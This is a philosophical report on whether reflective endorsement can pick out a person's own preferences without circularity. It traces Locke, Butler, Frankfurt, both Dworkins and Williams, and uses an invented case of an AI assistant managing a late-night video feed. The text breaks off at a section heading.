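# Can reflective endorsement identify a person's preferences without circularity?

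## Why a preference may not show what a person values

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of one of their own preferences after assessing it critically. Under a reflective endorsement test, a preference counts as truly the person's own only if they approve of it in this way. The philosophers Gerald Dworkin and Ronald Dworkin each gave a version of the test, and designers of AI systems have begun to use similar wording to say what a system should do for its users. The main objection, which draws on Bernard Williams, is that approval can't establish whether a preference is truly the person's own until someone can say what makes the person qualified to judge.

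An invented case shows why anyone would want such a test. Ruth opens a feed of short videos at about eleven each night and scrolls until two. She says she wants to stop. An AI assistant on her phone learns from what she does and arranges her evenings accordingly. It picks the videos and can close the app.

In this report, a preference is a disposition to choose or favour one option over another, whether or not the person approves of having it. Ruth has a preference for scrolling, but she would also like not to feel the pull of the next video. Philosophers who follow Harry Frankfurt call this desire about a desire a second-order desire. A person endorses a preference when she has examined it critically and approves of it. A second-order desire can form without such examination. For example, Ruth might wish the pull away only because a colleague laughed at her that morning. In *Recommended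 Selves*, a philosophical article on recommendation algorithms and authenticity, Brown (2026) treats second-order desires as reflectively endorsed by definition. This report distinguishes the two because a second-order desire may not survive scrutiny.

The assistant is a small example of value learning, which is building an AI system that infers what people value from their behaviour, statements or feedback and acts on it. The AI safety essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding form, in which the system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour. This function scores outcomes numerically and captures what people care about, so that by maximising it the system could do better for them than they would do for themselves. For Ruth, that might mean going by her extrapolated preferences, which are what she would prefer under specified improvements, for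 instance if she had slept properly and knew what the lost hours were doing to her.

### Copying her and obeying her

Suppose the assistant counts each video she watches as a vote for more of the same. Brown lists six possible explanations for a single event, in which a person skips one video and stops for twelve seconds at another. The person may enjoy videos like the second one and want more. It may have caught the eye of someone who has no preference between the two, who would rather have watched the skipped one, or who thinks both are a waste of time. The person may be watching out of hatred, or may not be watching at all because a spouse has started talking. A system that has only the twelve seconds to go on cannot tell these apart. Brown takes this point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that choices alone do not show what a person wants. Someone who sees a smoker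 light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying it or feeling ashamed.

A platform that cares only about its users' welfare could still mistake what they do for what they value. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model such a platform, which sees only its users' behaviour. They compare it to a party host who refills an empty crisp bowl when the guest who emptied it was hoping it would go away. Comments from the young adults who took part in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) suggest that engagement metrics also persist because they suit platforms' commercial incentives.

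In their model the user has two parts. An impulsive part goes on to the next video whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability *p*. Otherwise a forward-looking part decides, and after each video it has a probability *q* of still wanting more. Some illustrative numbers for Ruth show what follows. Each video costs her time worth 1. It is worth 1.5 to her until she has had enough, and nothing after that. With *q* at 0.9 she has had enough after ten videos on average, and the impulsive part then keeps her for another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos, each a pure loss. Her expected net benefit from a session is

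(1.5 − 1) × 10 − *p*/(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.5, she watches 11 videos on average and gets a net benefit of 4. If the assistant finds catchier videos and *p* rises to 0.8, she watches 14 and her net benefit is 1. The assistant records a rise in engagement of more than a quarter, while her benefit has fallen by three-quarters. Once *p* passes 5/6, a session leaves her worse off, and the forward-looking part stops opening the app.

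Kleinberg and colleagues base their model on an explicit stipulation that the forward-looking part's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. That is a sensible simplification in a theory of platforms, but in Ruth's case it assumes the answer, because the question is which part's preferences should count as hers.

An obedient assistant would take her at her word and lock the feed at eleven. There is decent evidence that many people mean it when they say such things. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 field experiment with about 2,000 American adults, some of whom could set daily time limits on their own apps. Of those, 89 percent used the limits, and the group's social media use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks. The paper estimates that self-control problems account for 31 percent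 of use, or 48 minutes a day.

That estimate compares what people do with what they would have chosen in advance, so it favors the earlier self, just as the model above favored the forward-looking part. People also vary. About 42 percent of the participants wanted no change in their phone use. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 percent of them and more than a hundred minutes for 13 percent. Allcott and colleagues also point out that people can use a product more than they would like and still get substantial value from it.

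Ruth could belong to any of these groups. By "stop" she may mean stopping at midnight, or deleting the app. She may say it because everyone she knows says it. Or these may be the only hours of the day she has to herself, and a lock at eleven would take away something she values but has never put into words.

Asking Ruth again may not help, because the question can shape the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research in which people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate but not when they hear its mortality rate, though the odds are identical. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference influences how it forms. Ruth may say yes if the assistant asks whether she would like three hours back, but no if it asks whether she would give up her evenings. Her answer also may not last. According to *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people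 sometimes rebuild their preferences after living with the consequences of decisions that an AI system supported.

### Reflection as the remedy

If neither Ruth's conduct nor her words settle what she values, the obvious next step is to ask what she would approve of on reflection. This would correct both assistants, since the one that copies her ignores her disapproval and the one that obeys her treats a tired remark as a considered judgment. Some people who build AI already favour this idea. *Position* (2026), a paper mainly for AI researchers and policymakers, urges them to align AI with "the values we aspire to rather than the preferences we reveal". Askell and Carlsmith turn the idea into a working rule in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave. Under this rule, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse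 that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may endorse it because they have no wish to learn how to write the code themselves, but someone who has said that they want to improve their own skills may not.

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang 2026) describes a browser extension of the same name that is similar to Ruth's assistant. While people browse YouTube Shorts, the extension prompts them to say what they want more or less of, then adjusts the feed. The paper distinguishes stated preferences, which people can give on demand, from "reflective preferences", which emerge as people go on considering their goals and values. In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to start any refinement themselves. The Compass group refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, against 0.14 in the other group. They wanted to see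 49 percent of the content in their feeds, against 20 percent in the other group.

Barua and colleagues call these results suggestive because the study had fifteen participants from a university population. A more important limit for Ruth is that participants mostly expressed preferences about topics, and seldom about pacing or compulsive use. She could train such a feed to show only videos she had asked for and still be watching at two in the morning.

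In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, one commenter suggests that a system might first learn how people want their lives to go, and then learn their values only from lives of that kind. The objection in reply is that this remedy assumes people can be wrong about everything except what they say about how they want their lives to go. The commenter concedes that people are almost certainly wrong about that too.

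### What is hers, who could know, and who may act

An appeal to reflection can be used to answer any of three questions: what makes a preference Ruth's own, how anyone could know that it is hers, and who may act on it. Answering one does not answer the others.

Brown gives an account of what makes a preference a person's own. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but, deep down, wants to paint. On Brown's account, her second-order desires, meaning her desires about her own desires, make her who she really is, even if they never govern what she does. By that standard, Ruth's preference for scrolling would not be her own even if she scrolled every night for the rest of her life. This claim about Ruth would be true or false even if nobody could ever find out which second-order desires she had.

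It is hard to find out whether a person endorses a preference. A doctoral thesis, *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, gives two reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that competing descriptions of a person's mental states can fit the same behaviour, and psychological research indicates that people have no introspective access to their own mental processes, so their reports may not show which description is correct. The thesis proposes that critical reflection should count only if it is conscious, because people could then report on it accurately. This makes endorsement easier to detect but narrows its definition, so a preference that a person had weighed without noticing would not count as endorsed.

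Even if the assistant knew for certain that Ruth disapproved of her scrolling, that knowledge would not give it the authority to lock her phone. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to respect the user's right to make decisions within their own life. Allcott and colleagues likewise want policy to bring behaviour into line with people's long-run preferences while preserving their agency. Ruth may set a limit on her own phone without proving anything about her deepest values. Authority is a harder question when someone else controls the settings. Barua and colleagues suggest that their techniques would let an adult shape the feed of an elderly parent, and the parent's hypothetical approval is a weaker justification for that than the parent's consent.

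### Circular definitions, circular proofs and mutual support

Critics call the endorsement test circular, which can mean different things. A circular definition explains a term by means of itself. For example, someone might say that a preference is Ruth's own if she approves of it on sound reflection, and then explain that reflection is sound when it approves the preferences that are her own. Each explanation depends on the other, so together they fit any verdict. If we assume that the wish to sleep is hers, then the reflection that approves it is sound, and so the wish is hers. The same steps would favour the scrolling if we assumed that the scrolling was hers.

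A proof of reliability can be circular even when all its terms are clearly defined. The philosopher William Alston named this fault epistemic circularity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains it with a track-record argument for the senses. Someone collects many beliefs that came from perception, checks that they are true, and concludes that perception is reliable. The conclusion is not one of the premises, but the person could check the premises only by using perception again. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, compared such attempts to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. In a more recent example, a driver named Roxanne relies on her petrol gauge to tell how full the tank is, notes each time that the reading matches the tank, and concludes that the gauge is accurate. Ruth would be doing the same if she asked herself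 each morning whether the previous morning's judgement about her evenings had been right and, after fifty yeses, concluded that her morning judgement was trustworthy.

Philosophers disagree about how bad this is. Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) is mostly optimistic. He argued that if a source only has to be reliable, and nobody has to know beforehand that it is, then the premises can be justified and the conclusion can inherit their justification. He also held that there is no other way to argue for the reliability of perception, memory and reasoning. Critics such as Richard Fumerton and Jonathan Vogel reply that a theory that lets Roxanne gain knowledge this way must be wrong.

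Alston also saw that a believer in crystal balls could offer the same kind of argument, so it cannot separate the sources that deserve trust from those that do not. Ruth's whole difficulty is deciding which of her own judgements deserves trust. Perception in general has no serious rival, but her morning judgement conflicts with the one she makes at night. At one a.m. she may be quite sure that the night is hers to waste, and she could use that judgement to support itself as easily as she could the morning one.

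Mutual support among beliefs resembles circularity but is often harmless. Ruth believes that she values being alert with her children. She remembers regretting most of her late nights, her phone's log shows when they happened, and her sister has noticed that she is short-tempered after them. Each of these makes the others more credible, but none defines another, and any of them could be false. The log and her sister's observations add support because they do not depend on Ruth's verdict about herself. Agreement among beliefs from a single source would add much less. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports James Van Cleve's objection that coherence alone would again permit Roxanne's reasoning, except that she would come to know the premises and the conclusion at the same time. Lammenranta argues in *Circularity and Stability* that coherence also fails if the aim is to evaluate our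 sources of belief from outside them.

Outside evidence of this kind can correct Ruth about facts, such as how late she was up or how she behaved the next day. It cannot so easily show that her morning self judges well what those facts are worth. This is an instance of the problem of the criterion: we need to know which judge is reliable before we can tell which verdicts to trust, but we need some correct verdicts to tell which judge is reliable. One way out is to start from the verdicts. For example, according to *Epistemology, Circularity in*, a criterion must be mistaken if it implies that people do not know they were alive yesterday. Similarly, most people would reject an account of good reflection if it had Ruth approving of nights that ruin her health. But they would then be choosing the judge by its verdicts, so the judge's approval could no longer serve as evidence that those verdicts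 were right.

To avoid circularity, the endorsement test needs a description of Ruth's ability to assess her preferences that does not mention which preferences she ought to approve. It is unclear whether anyone can tell when Ruth is judging well without already knowing whether she should put the phone down.

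## How the endorsement test works and where it came from

A person's judging capacity is her ability to assess her preferences, as distinct from the preferences themselves. Philosophers described such a capacity long before either Dworkin wrote about it. They disagreed about which faculty does the judging and what it should judge, and some of the problems with the modern tests go back to those disagreements.

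### Locke, Butler, Mill and Sidgwick

In the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694), John Locke described a drinker with a problem much like Ruth's. The man knows that he is ruining his health and using up his estate, and between drinking hours he resolves to stop. But when the usual hour comes, he misses his companions and his drink, and he goes to the tavern. Locke concluded that people act on whichever uneasiness presses hardest at the moment, even when they can see a greater good elsewhere. But he also thought that they can suspend a desire, holding off from acting on it while they examine what they want and weigh it against other things. They do this with the understanding, the faculty they also use to judge matters of fact. At eleven o'clock Ruth could put the phone down for a minute and work out how three more hours of videos would affect her happiness.

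Locke's question is about the videos, not about whether the wish to watch them is truly Ruth's. It is also unclear what would get her to pause. The New England theologian Jonathan Edwards objected in 1754 that suspending a desire is itself an act of will, so it needs a motive like any other act of will. If Locke is right about uneasiness, Ruth will pause only on nights when some unease about scrolling already outweighs the pull of the next video, which are the nights when she least needs to pause.

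Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, distinguished the strength of a motive from its authority. In his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), he compares an animal that follows bait into a trap with a man who sees the trap and goes in anyway because he wants the bait. Both follow their strongest desire. Butler argues that only the man acts against his nature, because human nature includes a settled concern for one's own interest that ranks above passing appetite. He gave the highest rank to conscience, by which people approve or disapprove of their own motives and actions, and wrote that it would "absolutely govern the world" if its power matched its "manifest authority."

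Butler is closer than Locke to the modern test because conscience, as he describes it, judges motives as well as their objects. He also explains how Ruth's disapproval could outrank her desire to scroll even if she scrolled every night. He based this ranking on the belief that God had placed conscience in people to govern them. Anyone who doesn't rely on that premise needs another reason why disapproval should outrank desire, and twentieth-century philosophers had great difficulty finding one.

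In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill relied on the judgment of other people. To tell which of two pleasures is better in kind, he proposed consulting people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, even knowing that it brings more discontent, it is the better pleasure. If they disagree, the majority decides. We can check whether someone is qualified to judge without knowing the right answer, because we need only find out whether they have tried both. But Mill then had to explain why some people who have known the higher pleasures settle for the lower ones. He replied that they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they gave them up. That may be true of some of them, but without separate evidence of the loss, Mill would be disqualifying judges because of their answers. His method also ranks pleasures for people in general. If everyone who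 had tried both preferred novels to short videos, Ruth would learn something about novels, but not whether her liking for the videos is her own.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (first edition 1874), Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good on the whole as what she would now desire if she accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to her and adequately realised them in imagination. The imagination condition matters for Ruth because, at eleven at night, she already knows that she will be tired tomorrow but lacks a vivid sense of what tomorrow afternoon will be like.

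Later philosophers built "full-information" theories of value on this definition, but Sidgwick was not satisfied with it. He saw that it involves only a prediction of what a person would desire, not a judgement that she ought to desire it. He preferred to define her good as what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason. This second definition has the normative authority that a prediction lacks, but we have to know what reason requires before we can apply it.

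### Frankfurt's ranked desires

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt asked which of her own motives a person wants to act on, and left aside what would be good for her. Sider defines Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a handout for metaphysics students. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A person's will is the desire that produces action. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be one's will.

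A second-order volition is a narrower notion than a second-order desire. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better. The doctor wants to desire the drug but does not want to act on that desire, so he has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

Frankfurt's best-known examples are addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug, hates the craving and wants a different desire to move him to act. When he gives in to the craving, he takes the drug against his will, in Frankfurt's sense. The willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which of his desires moves him. He may reason well about how to get the drug, but he never asks whether he wants to be someone who seeks it. Frankfurt held that a person exercises freedom of the will when she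 brings her will into line with her second-order volitions. In a passage reproduced in course notes from Pomona College, he says that people can also feel the lack of this freedom when the two agree, if they know that the agreement is "only a happy chance" and not their own doing.

 

Frankfurt was writing about free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explain that later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, the condition of governing one's own life. Frankfurt allowed that someone might form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what was at stake. An addict who turned against his craving on a whim would still count as unwilling on this account, though Gerald Dworkin's test requires more.

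### Gerald Dworkin's test

Gerald Dworkin began with single actions, proposing in "Acting Freely" (1970), a year before Frankfurt's article, that people act freely when they act for reasons they do not mind acting from. A traveller who hands his purse to a robber has a good reason to do so, but he resents having to act on it, so he does not act freely. This standard is easy to meet, since a person who has never thought about her reasons may not mind them.

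Gerald Dworkin's *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) sets a higher standard. A person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and assimilates them to herself, and the process of identification must itself meet procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, a philosophy thesis that tries Gerald Dworkin's account out on two novels, calls these the authenticity condition and the condition of procedural independence. Together they give a procedure:

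1. The person picks out a preference that moves her to act.
2. She reflects on it critically, and asks whether she wants to be the kind of person whom it moves.
3. She either identifies with the preference or finds that she resents it.
4. If nothing has influenced her reflection in a way that makes it alien to her, the result stands.

The third step contains a long-standing ambiguity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, to identify with a desire can mean to acknowledge it as part of oneself or to approve of it. Acknowledgement is too weak, because people can recognise an addiction as part of themselves. Approval may be too strong, because most people dislike some traits that are still authentically theirs. For example, a man may wish he were less stubborn and still regard his stubbornness as his own.

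Vice tries to find a middle position by borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Berofsky. A person can appropriate a motive, which means accepting it into her sense of who she is, without endorsing it, as long as she isn't so alienated from it that the conflict tears her apart. This is a plausible account of what belongs to a person's character, but it is less useful for deciding what to do about Ruth's phone, because she might ruefully accept that she is a person who scrolls and still want help to stop.

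The fourth step deals with people whose reflection someone else has corrupted. Gerald Dworkin's examples are hypnotic suggestion, manipulation, coercive persuasion and subliminal influence. Good advice and a good education also change how people reflect, but for the better. The theory therefore has to separate influences that subvert a person's critical faculties from those that promote them. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, says that such a theory must spell out the conditions that distinguish the two. Whether anyone can do so without circularity is a question for later.

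Procedural independence concerns only how a person comes to her values. She may decide to obey an abbot or a commanding officer for the rest of her life and still be autonomous, if she accepts this way of living on her own. Some philosophers would also require substantive independence, which rules out certain lives whatever the person thinks of them. The main reason against this requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that only people whose way of life the theorist found acceptable would count as autonomous, so autonomy could no longer protect anyone from having that theorist's values imposed on them.

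### From identification to capacity

By the time of *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin had come to think that autonomy depended on being able to ask whether to identify with one's reasons for acting, rather than on actually identifying with them. He defined autonomy as a second-order capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values.

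One of his arguments was that a person can identify with a desire on Monday and reject it on Tuesday, whereas autonomy characterises a whole way of living, and we can assess it only over long stretches of a life. Another was that the clearest cases of interference, such as a lobotomy, damage a person's ability to identify with any desire, rather than altering particular identifications. The change also removes an odd consequence of requiring only agreement between the levels, which is that an unwilling addict could become autonomous by ceasing to mind his addiction.

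Gerald Dworkin did not want to limit this capacity to intellectuals. He described a farmer with little schooling, living in an isolated community, who has shaped his life by reflection without being aware of it. Dworkin's view is fairer to the farmer than that of the doctoral thesis discussed earlier, which would count only conscious reflection, but it gives an observer less evidence to work with.

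Vice objects that a capacity is not enough. On that view, someone who had every skill that reflection requires but never used any of them would still count as autonomous. Vice's example is Isabel Archer, the heroine of Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*. She has intelligence and money, but other people prevent her from directing her own life. Vice replies to the argument from lobotomy that we object to damage to the capacity because we care about what a person does with it, so the example does not show that using it is unimportant. As for the argument about time, a person need not examine her motives afresh whenever she acts. She may have settled her attitude to a certain kind of desire years ago and be able to give her reasons if someone asks.

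These replies are persuasive if the aim is to find out whether a particular preference is someone's own. The 1988 definition describes an autonomous person reasonably well, as it was meant to, but two people with equal capacities may have opposite attitudes to the same preference. An endorsement test for preferences has to be based on those attitudes, so it requires the 1981 version.

Vice raises a further objection that also applies to that version. The butler Stevens, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, has thought at length about what makes a great butler and identifies completely with the ideal of dignified service. Vice argues that he meets both of Gerald Dworkin's conditions but is clearly not autonomous, because the content of his values keeps him from the kind of reflection that might have changed his life. Vice would replace the two conditions with "radical reflection"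 and the competence to act on its results. Gerald Dworkin could answer that Stevens is autonomous but has made a sad mistake. Reath confirms that the theory permits this answer, since under it any values are consistent with autonomy as long as the person accepts them on her own. Many readers of the novel will find it hard to believe that Stevens accepted his values on his own.

### The regress objection

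Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin both let a person's higher-order attitudes determine whether her lower-order ones are her own. Suppose the wish to scroll is not Ruth's own because she wishes she did not have it. Critics ask what makes this second wish hers. If it is hers because she approves of it at a third level, they can ask the same about that approval, and so on without end. If the series stops, it stops at an attitude she has not endorsed. It is then hard to see why that attitude should overrule the wish to scroll, which was rejected only because she did not endorse it.

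Gary Watson argued in "Free Agency" (1975) that second-order volitions have no special authority, because they are themselves desires. Adding one to a conflict of desires only adds another competing desire. The second-order attitude may even be less trustworthy than the desire it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that oppression can taint a person's reflective judgements as much as her everyday decisions, and that people often use reflection to rationalise. For example, a woman raised to believe that wives should obey may disapprove, on reflection, of her own flashes of anger, even though the anger may be the better guide to what she values.

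Frankfurt replied several times over about twenty years. In 1971 he remarked that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher order. Gerald Dworkin likewise observed that people do not, and perhaps cannot, go on doing this for long. Both are surely right about human psychology, but the critics wanted to know why the level at which a person stops has authority. Fatigue doesn't explain that, because it could make her stop at any level.

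In the same article Frankfurt said that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so that no further question remains. Watson thought this arbitrary, since refusing to ask a question does not answer it. Frankfurt's "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) answers this objection by comparing reflection on a desire to checking a sum. Someone adds up a column of figures, checks the total, and perhaps checks it again by another method. She could go on checking forever, but it is reasonable to stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same result. A person can stop reflecting on a desire in the same way.

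The comparison with sums shows that stopping need not be arbitrary. Stopping is not arbitrary for sums because there is a correct total whatever the person believes, and her methods have a good record of finding it. Nobody has a comparable record for Ruth's judgements about her evenings. Her confidence that more reflection would give the same result might come from being right or from making the same mistake every time.

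Frankfurt's last reply, in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), was that identifying with a desire requires no further act or attitude. The person only has to be satisfied with the desire, meaning that she feels no restlessness to change it. The absence of restlessness does not need endorsing, so the regress ends. The drawback is that satisfaction can come from any source, including a drug or a skilful indoctrinator. Frankfurt accepted this, holding that how people came by their motives makes no difference if they identify with them.

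*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) describes two rival answers to the regress. The "structural" answer looks at how a person's attitudes fit together now, and the "procedural" answer looks at how she arrived at them. Gerald Dworkin could not accept the structural answer, because procedural independence is a condition on how people come to identify with their motives. He added that he was analysing autonomous persons, not autonomous acts of reflection, so he saw no need to ask whether each act of reflection was itself autonomous. The procedural answer stops the regress because an attitude can get its authority from how a person formed it, without approval from a higher-order attitude. But it then needs an account of which ways of forming an attitude are good.

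### Ronald Dworkin's endorsement constraint

Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, came to endorsement through a different question, whether a government could improve people's lives by making them live in ways they saw no value in. His main discussion is in the lectures "Foundations of Liberal Equality", which he later included in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000).

Ronald Dworkin began by dividing a person's interests into two kinds. Her volitional interests are in having or doing what she happens to want, while her critical interests are in having or doing what she should want, because her life would be worse without it. Dworkin wanted to sail well, but did not think his life would have been poorer if sailing had never appealed to him. He also wanted to be close to his children, and he thought that someone who did not want this would be missing something. People can be wrong about their critical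 interests. For example, a man may spend forty years on a project he believes in, even though it was never worth doing.

Ronald Dworkin distinguished two views about whether a person must endorse a good thing for it to improve her life. On the additive view, it improves her life whether or not she endorses it, and improves it more if she does. On the constitutive view, which he held, it contributes nothing unless she endorses it. Philosophers call this requirement the endorsement constraint. In Dworkin's example, many people love a misanthrope who thinks their love is worthless, so on the constitutive view their love does not make his life better.

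A crude formula brings out the difference. Let *g* be the value that something would have in a person's life if she endorsed it, and let *e* be 1 if she endorses it and 0 if she does not. On the constitutive view, the thing contributes

*e* × *g*.

On the additive view, a good that a person doesn't endorse still contributes some of its value, and endorsement would add the rest. Suppose the misanthrope's friends offer him affection worth 10, which he doesn't endorse. He gets nothing from it on the constitutive view and perhaps 6 on the additive view. On both views *g* can be low, so endorsing a worthless thing does not make it worth having.

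Ronald Dworkin defended the constraint by appeal to integrity. He thought a life that goes against a person's own convictions about how to live cannot be better for her than a life at peace with them. He also compared living well to meeting a challenge with skill. We do not give a performer credit for an effect she was trying to avoid, and similarly a prayer does nothing for the life of someone who says it under threat and thinks it pointless. If so, critical paternalism, which is coercing people for the sake of their critical interests, is self-defeating, because people do not benefit when the state makes them go through the motions of a good life.

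Someone could try to get around this by coercing people first and winning their approval afterwards. Ronald Dworkin did not rule this out altogether. A child whose parents make him practise the piano may later agree that it improved his life, and if he does not, he has lost little. But Dworkin held that a person's endorsement does not show that a change made her life better if the means used to bring it about lessened her ability to assess it reflectively. He thought that threats of criminal punishment usually lessen that ability, even if the conversions that follow are sincere.

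### Wilkinson's criticisms

Wilkinson (2009), in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, rejects the constraint on three grounds. Wilkinson first argues that, for some important mistakes people make about their lives, the constraint is either not credible or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Ronald Dworkin wants.

The formula helps show how such a dilemma can arise. Suppose *g* is negative, as it would be for a painful illness. If the constraint covered bad things as well as good ones, an illness that nobody endorses would do no harm, which is not credible. So it must cover only good things. But much paternalism keeps people away from bad things. A law that stops a man from ruining himself at a casino may make his life less bad even if he sees no value in the law, and a constraint on good things gives no reason to think otherwise.

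Ronald Dworkin's defenders can save part of the position. Some goods, such as prayer and probably friendship, plainly depend on what a person thinks of them, and for these the endorsement constraint looks right. But health and freedom from pain benefit a person even if she never thinks about them. Defenders can also say that stopping the gambler leaves him with an empty evening, and that nothing good will fill it unless he sees some value in what he does instead. This reply concedes that coercion can sometimes benefit people without their endorsement. There may still be strong objections to coercion, but they will have to concern who has the authority to interfere.

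Wilkinson's next criticism is that the constraint cannot give sensible results when people change their minds about the value of their lives. Imagine a nun who values her life in the convent for twenty years, then loses her faith and regards those years as a waste. If her latest view counts, the twenty years lose their value. If her view at the time counts, they keep it, but then the boy who hated his piano lessons got nothing from them, and Ronald Dworkin wanted to allow that he might have. If it is enough to have endorsed something at any time, a moment's enthusiasm would be enough. The condition about weakened judgement excludes cases in which something damaged the person's ability to assess her life, but the nun may have been thinking clearly both times. This criticism seems the hardest to answer, and it is stronger still in the case of Margo, from Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion*.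 As *The Importance of Being Important* (2009) recounts, she signed an advance directive while competent and now has severe dementia.

Wilkinson also argues that the appeal to integrity does not support Ronald Dworkin's opposition to paternalism. One possible reason is that people do many things without any conviction that they ought to. The argument from integrity is strong against a law that makes people attend church, because such a law forces unbelievers to live against their convictions. But a gambler may have no view about the place of roulette in a good life, so closing the casino does not make him betray one. The argument therefore makes a much stronger case for protecting people's considered ways of living than for protecting their habits.

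### Both tests on the feed

The two Dworkins ask different questions, and Gerald Dworkin's changed between 1981 and 1988.

| Test | What it takes in | Who judges | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald Dworkin, 1981 | A preference, and the person's attitude to it after critical reflection | The person, if nothing has made her reflection alien to her | Whether the preference is her own |
| Gerald Dworkin, 1988 | How she conducts her life over a long period | The person, by means of a capacity that she may seldom use | Whether she is an autonomous person |
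| Ronald Dworkin | Something good in her life, and her view of its value | The person, if the means of winning her approval left her able to assess it | Whether it can make her life better |

Suppose Ruth thinks about her evenings on a Sunday morning, after a good night's sleep. She considers her urge to watch the next video, asks whether she wants to be someone who is moved by it, and decides she does not. By the 1981 test, the preference for scrolling is not her own, provided her reflection was independent. An assistant that trusted this result would stop treating each video she watches as evidence that she wants more.

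If her reflection was not independent, the assistant learns much less. For example, if a stranger hypnotised her into despising her phone, her rejection of scrolling fails the fourth step. This does not mean that she endorses scrolling, because she has not yet given an independent answer. The assistant would have to wait for one, and in the meantime it must still decide what to do with the feed at eleven o'clock.

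Under the 1988 definition, Ruth is an autonomous person because she can examine her habits and try to change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes smokers as autonomous in general, though some of them cannot control their smoking. The assistant did not need to ask whether Ruth is an autonomous person, and the answer does not determine what should happen to the feed.

In Ronald Dworkin's terms, Ruth has a volitional interest in the videos because she wants to watch them, but she does not think her life would be poorer if she had never wanted to. She does think it would be poorer if she had never wanted to be alert with her children. If the assistant locks the feed at eleven without asking, she can still benefit, because she values the rest and what it lets her do the next day. If the assistant instead replaced the videos with Italian lessons, and she followed them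 only because they were on the screen, the lessons would add nothing to her life until she saw some point in them.

The tests can also give different results for a preference that Ruth approves of. She might conclude on Sunday that these are the only hours she has to herself and that she is content to spend them on videos. The preference is now hers by Gerald Dworkin's 1981 test, regardless of the value of the videos. Ronald Dworkin would allow that she might be mistaken, and that a better use of the time would have improved her life if she had come to value it. In his view, her approval is necessary but not sufficient for the videos to be good for her.

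The two Dworkins agree on one variation of the case. The assistant locks the feed, and every night, when Ruth is too tired to argue, it shows her a message saying that good mothers are asleep by eleven. A month later, she says that the lock has improved her life. Ronald Dworkin would not count this endorsement if the messages had lessened her ability to assess the lock, and Gerald Dworkin would reject it because it lacks procedural independence. Both verdicts depend on comparing Ruth's ability to judge the lock before and after the messages, and neither Dworkin fully explained how to make that comparison.

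## Williams's objection: approval cannot certify itself

Ruth's approval of the lock after a month of bedtime messages counts only if she is still able to judge it. Bernard Williams discussed a similar problem in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), starting from Aristotle's view that a virtuous life would be good even for a man whose upbringing has left him unable to see its point. Anyone who agrees with Aristotle has to say that the man is wrong about his own interests, and Williams asked what could justify saying that about anyone.

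A person's real interests, as philosophers use the phrase, are the interests he has rather than those he thinks he has. The phrase has a bad reputation because Hegelian and Marxist writers applied it to politics, where people often cite someone's real interests as a reason for coercing him. Williams thought much of this suspicion was justified but some of it was misplaced, since a claim about a person's interests does not settle who may act on it. Giving up drink may be in Robinson's real interest, but that does not by itself give a friend, a doctor or the state the right to stop him drinking.

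### Errors that a person's own aims can correct

Sometimes nobody disputes that a person has mistaken his interests. Suppose a man drinks what he thinks is medicine, but it is cyanide. He wants to get well, so his existing preferences and the missing fact are enough to show that he should put the glass down, without appeal to better values than his. Williams treats confused reasoning the same way. If Ruth miscounted the hours until her alarm, she could correct the mistake by her own standards.

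Reasoning is a less clear-cut category than information, however. Many philosophers think it is irrational to favour a satisfaction simply because it will come sooner, while others follow Jeremy Bentham in treating nearness in time as a proper consideration. If Ruth prefers the next video to a good morning merely because the video comes first, she is making a mistake on the first view, but on the second she may simply have a preference that other people do not share. So even someone who promises to correct only her reasoning has to decide what counts as good reasoning.

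### Susan and the convert

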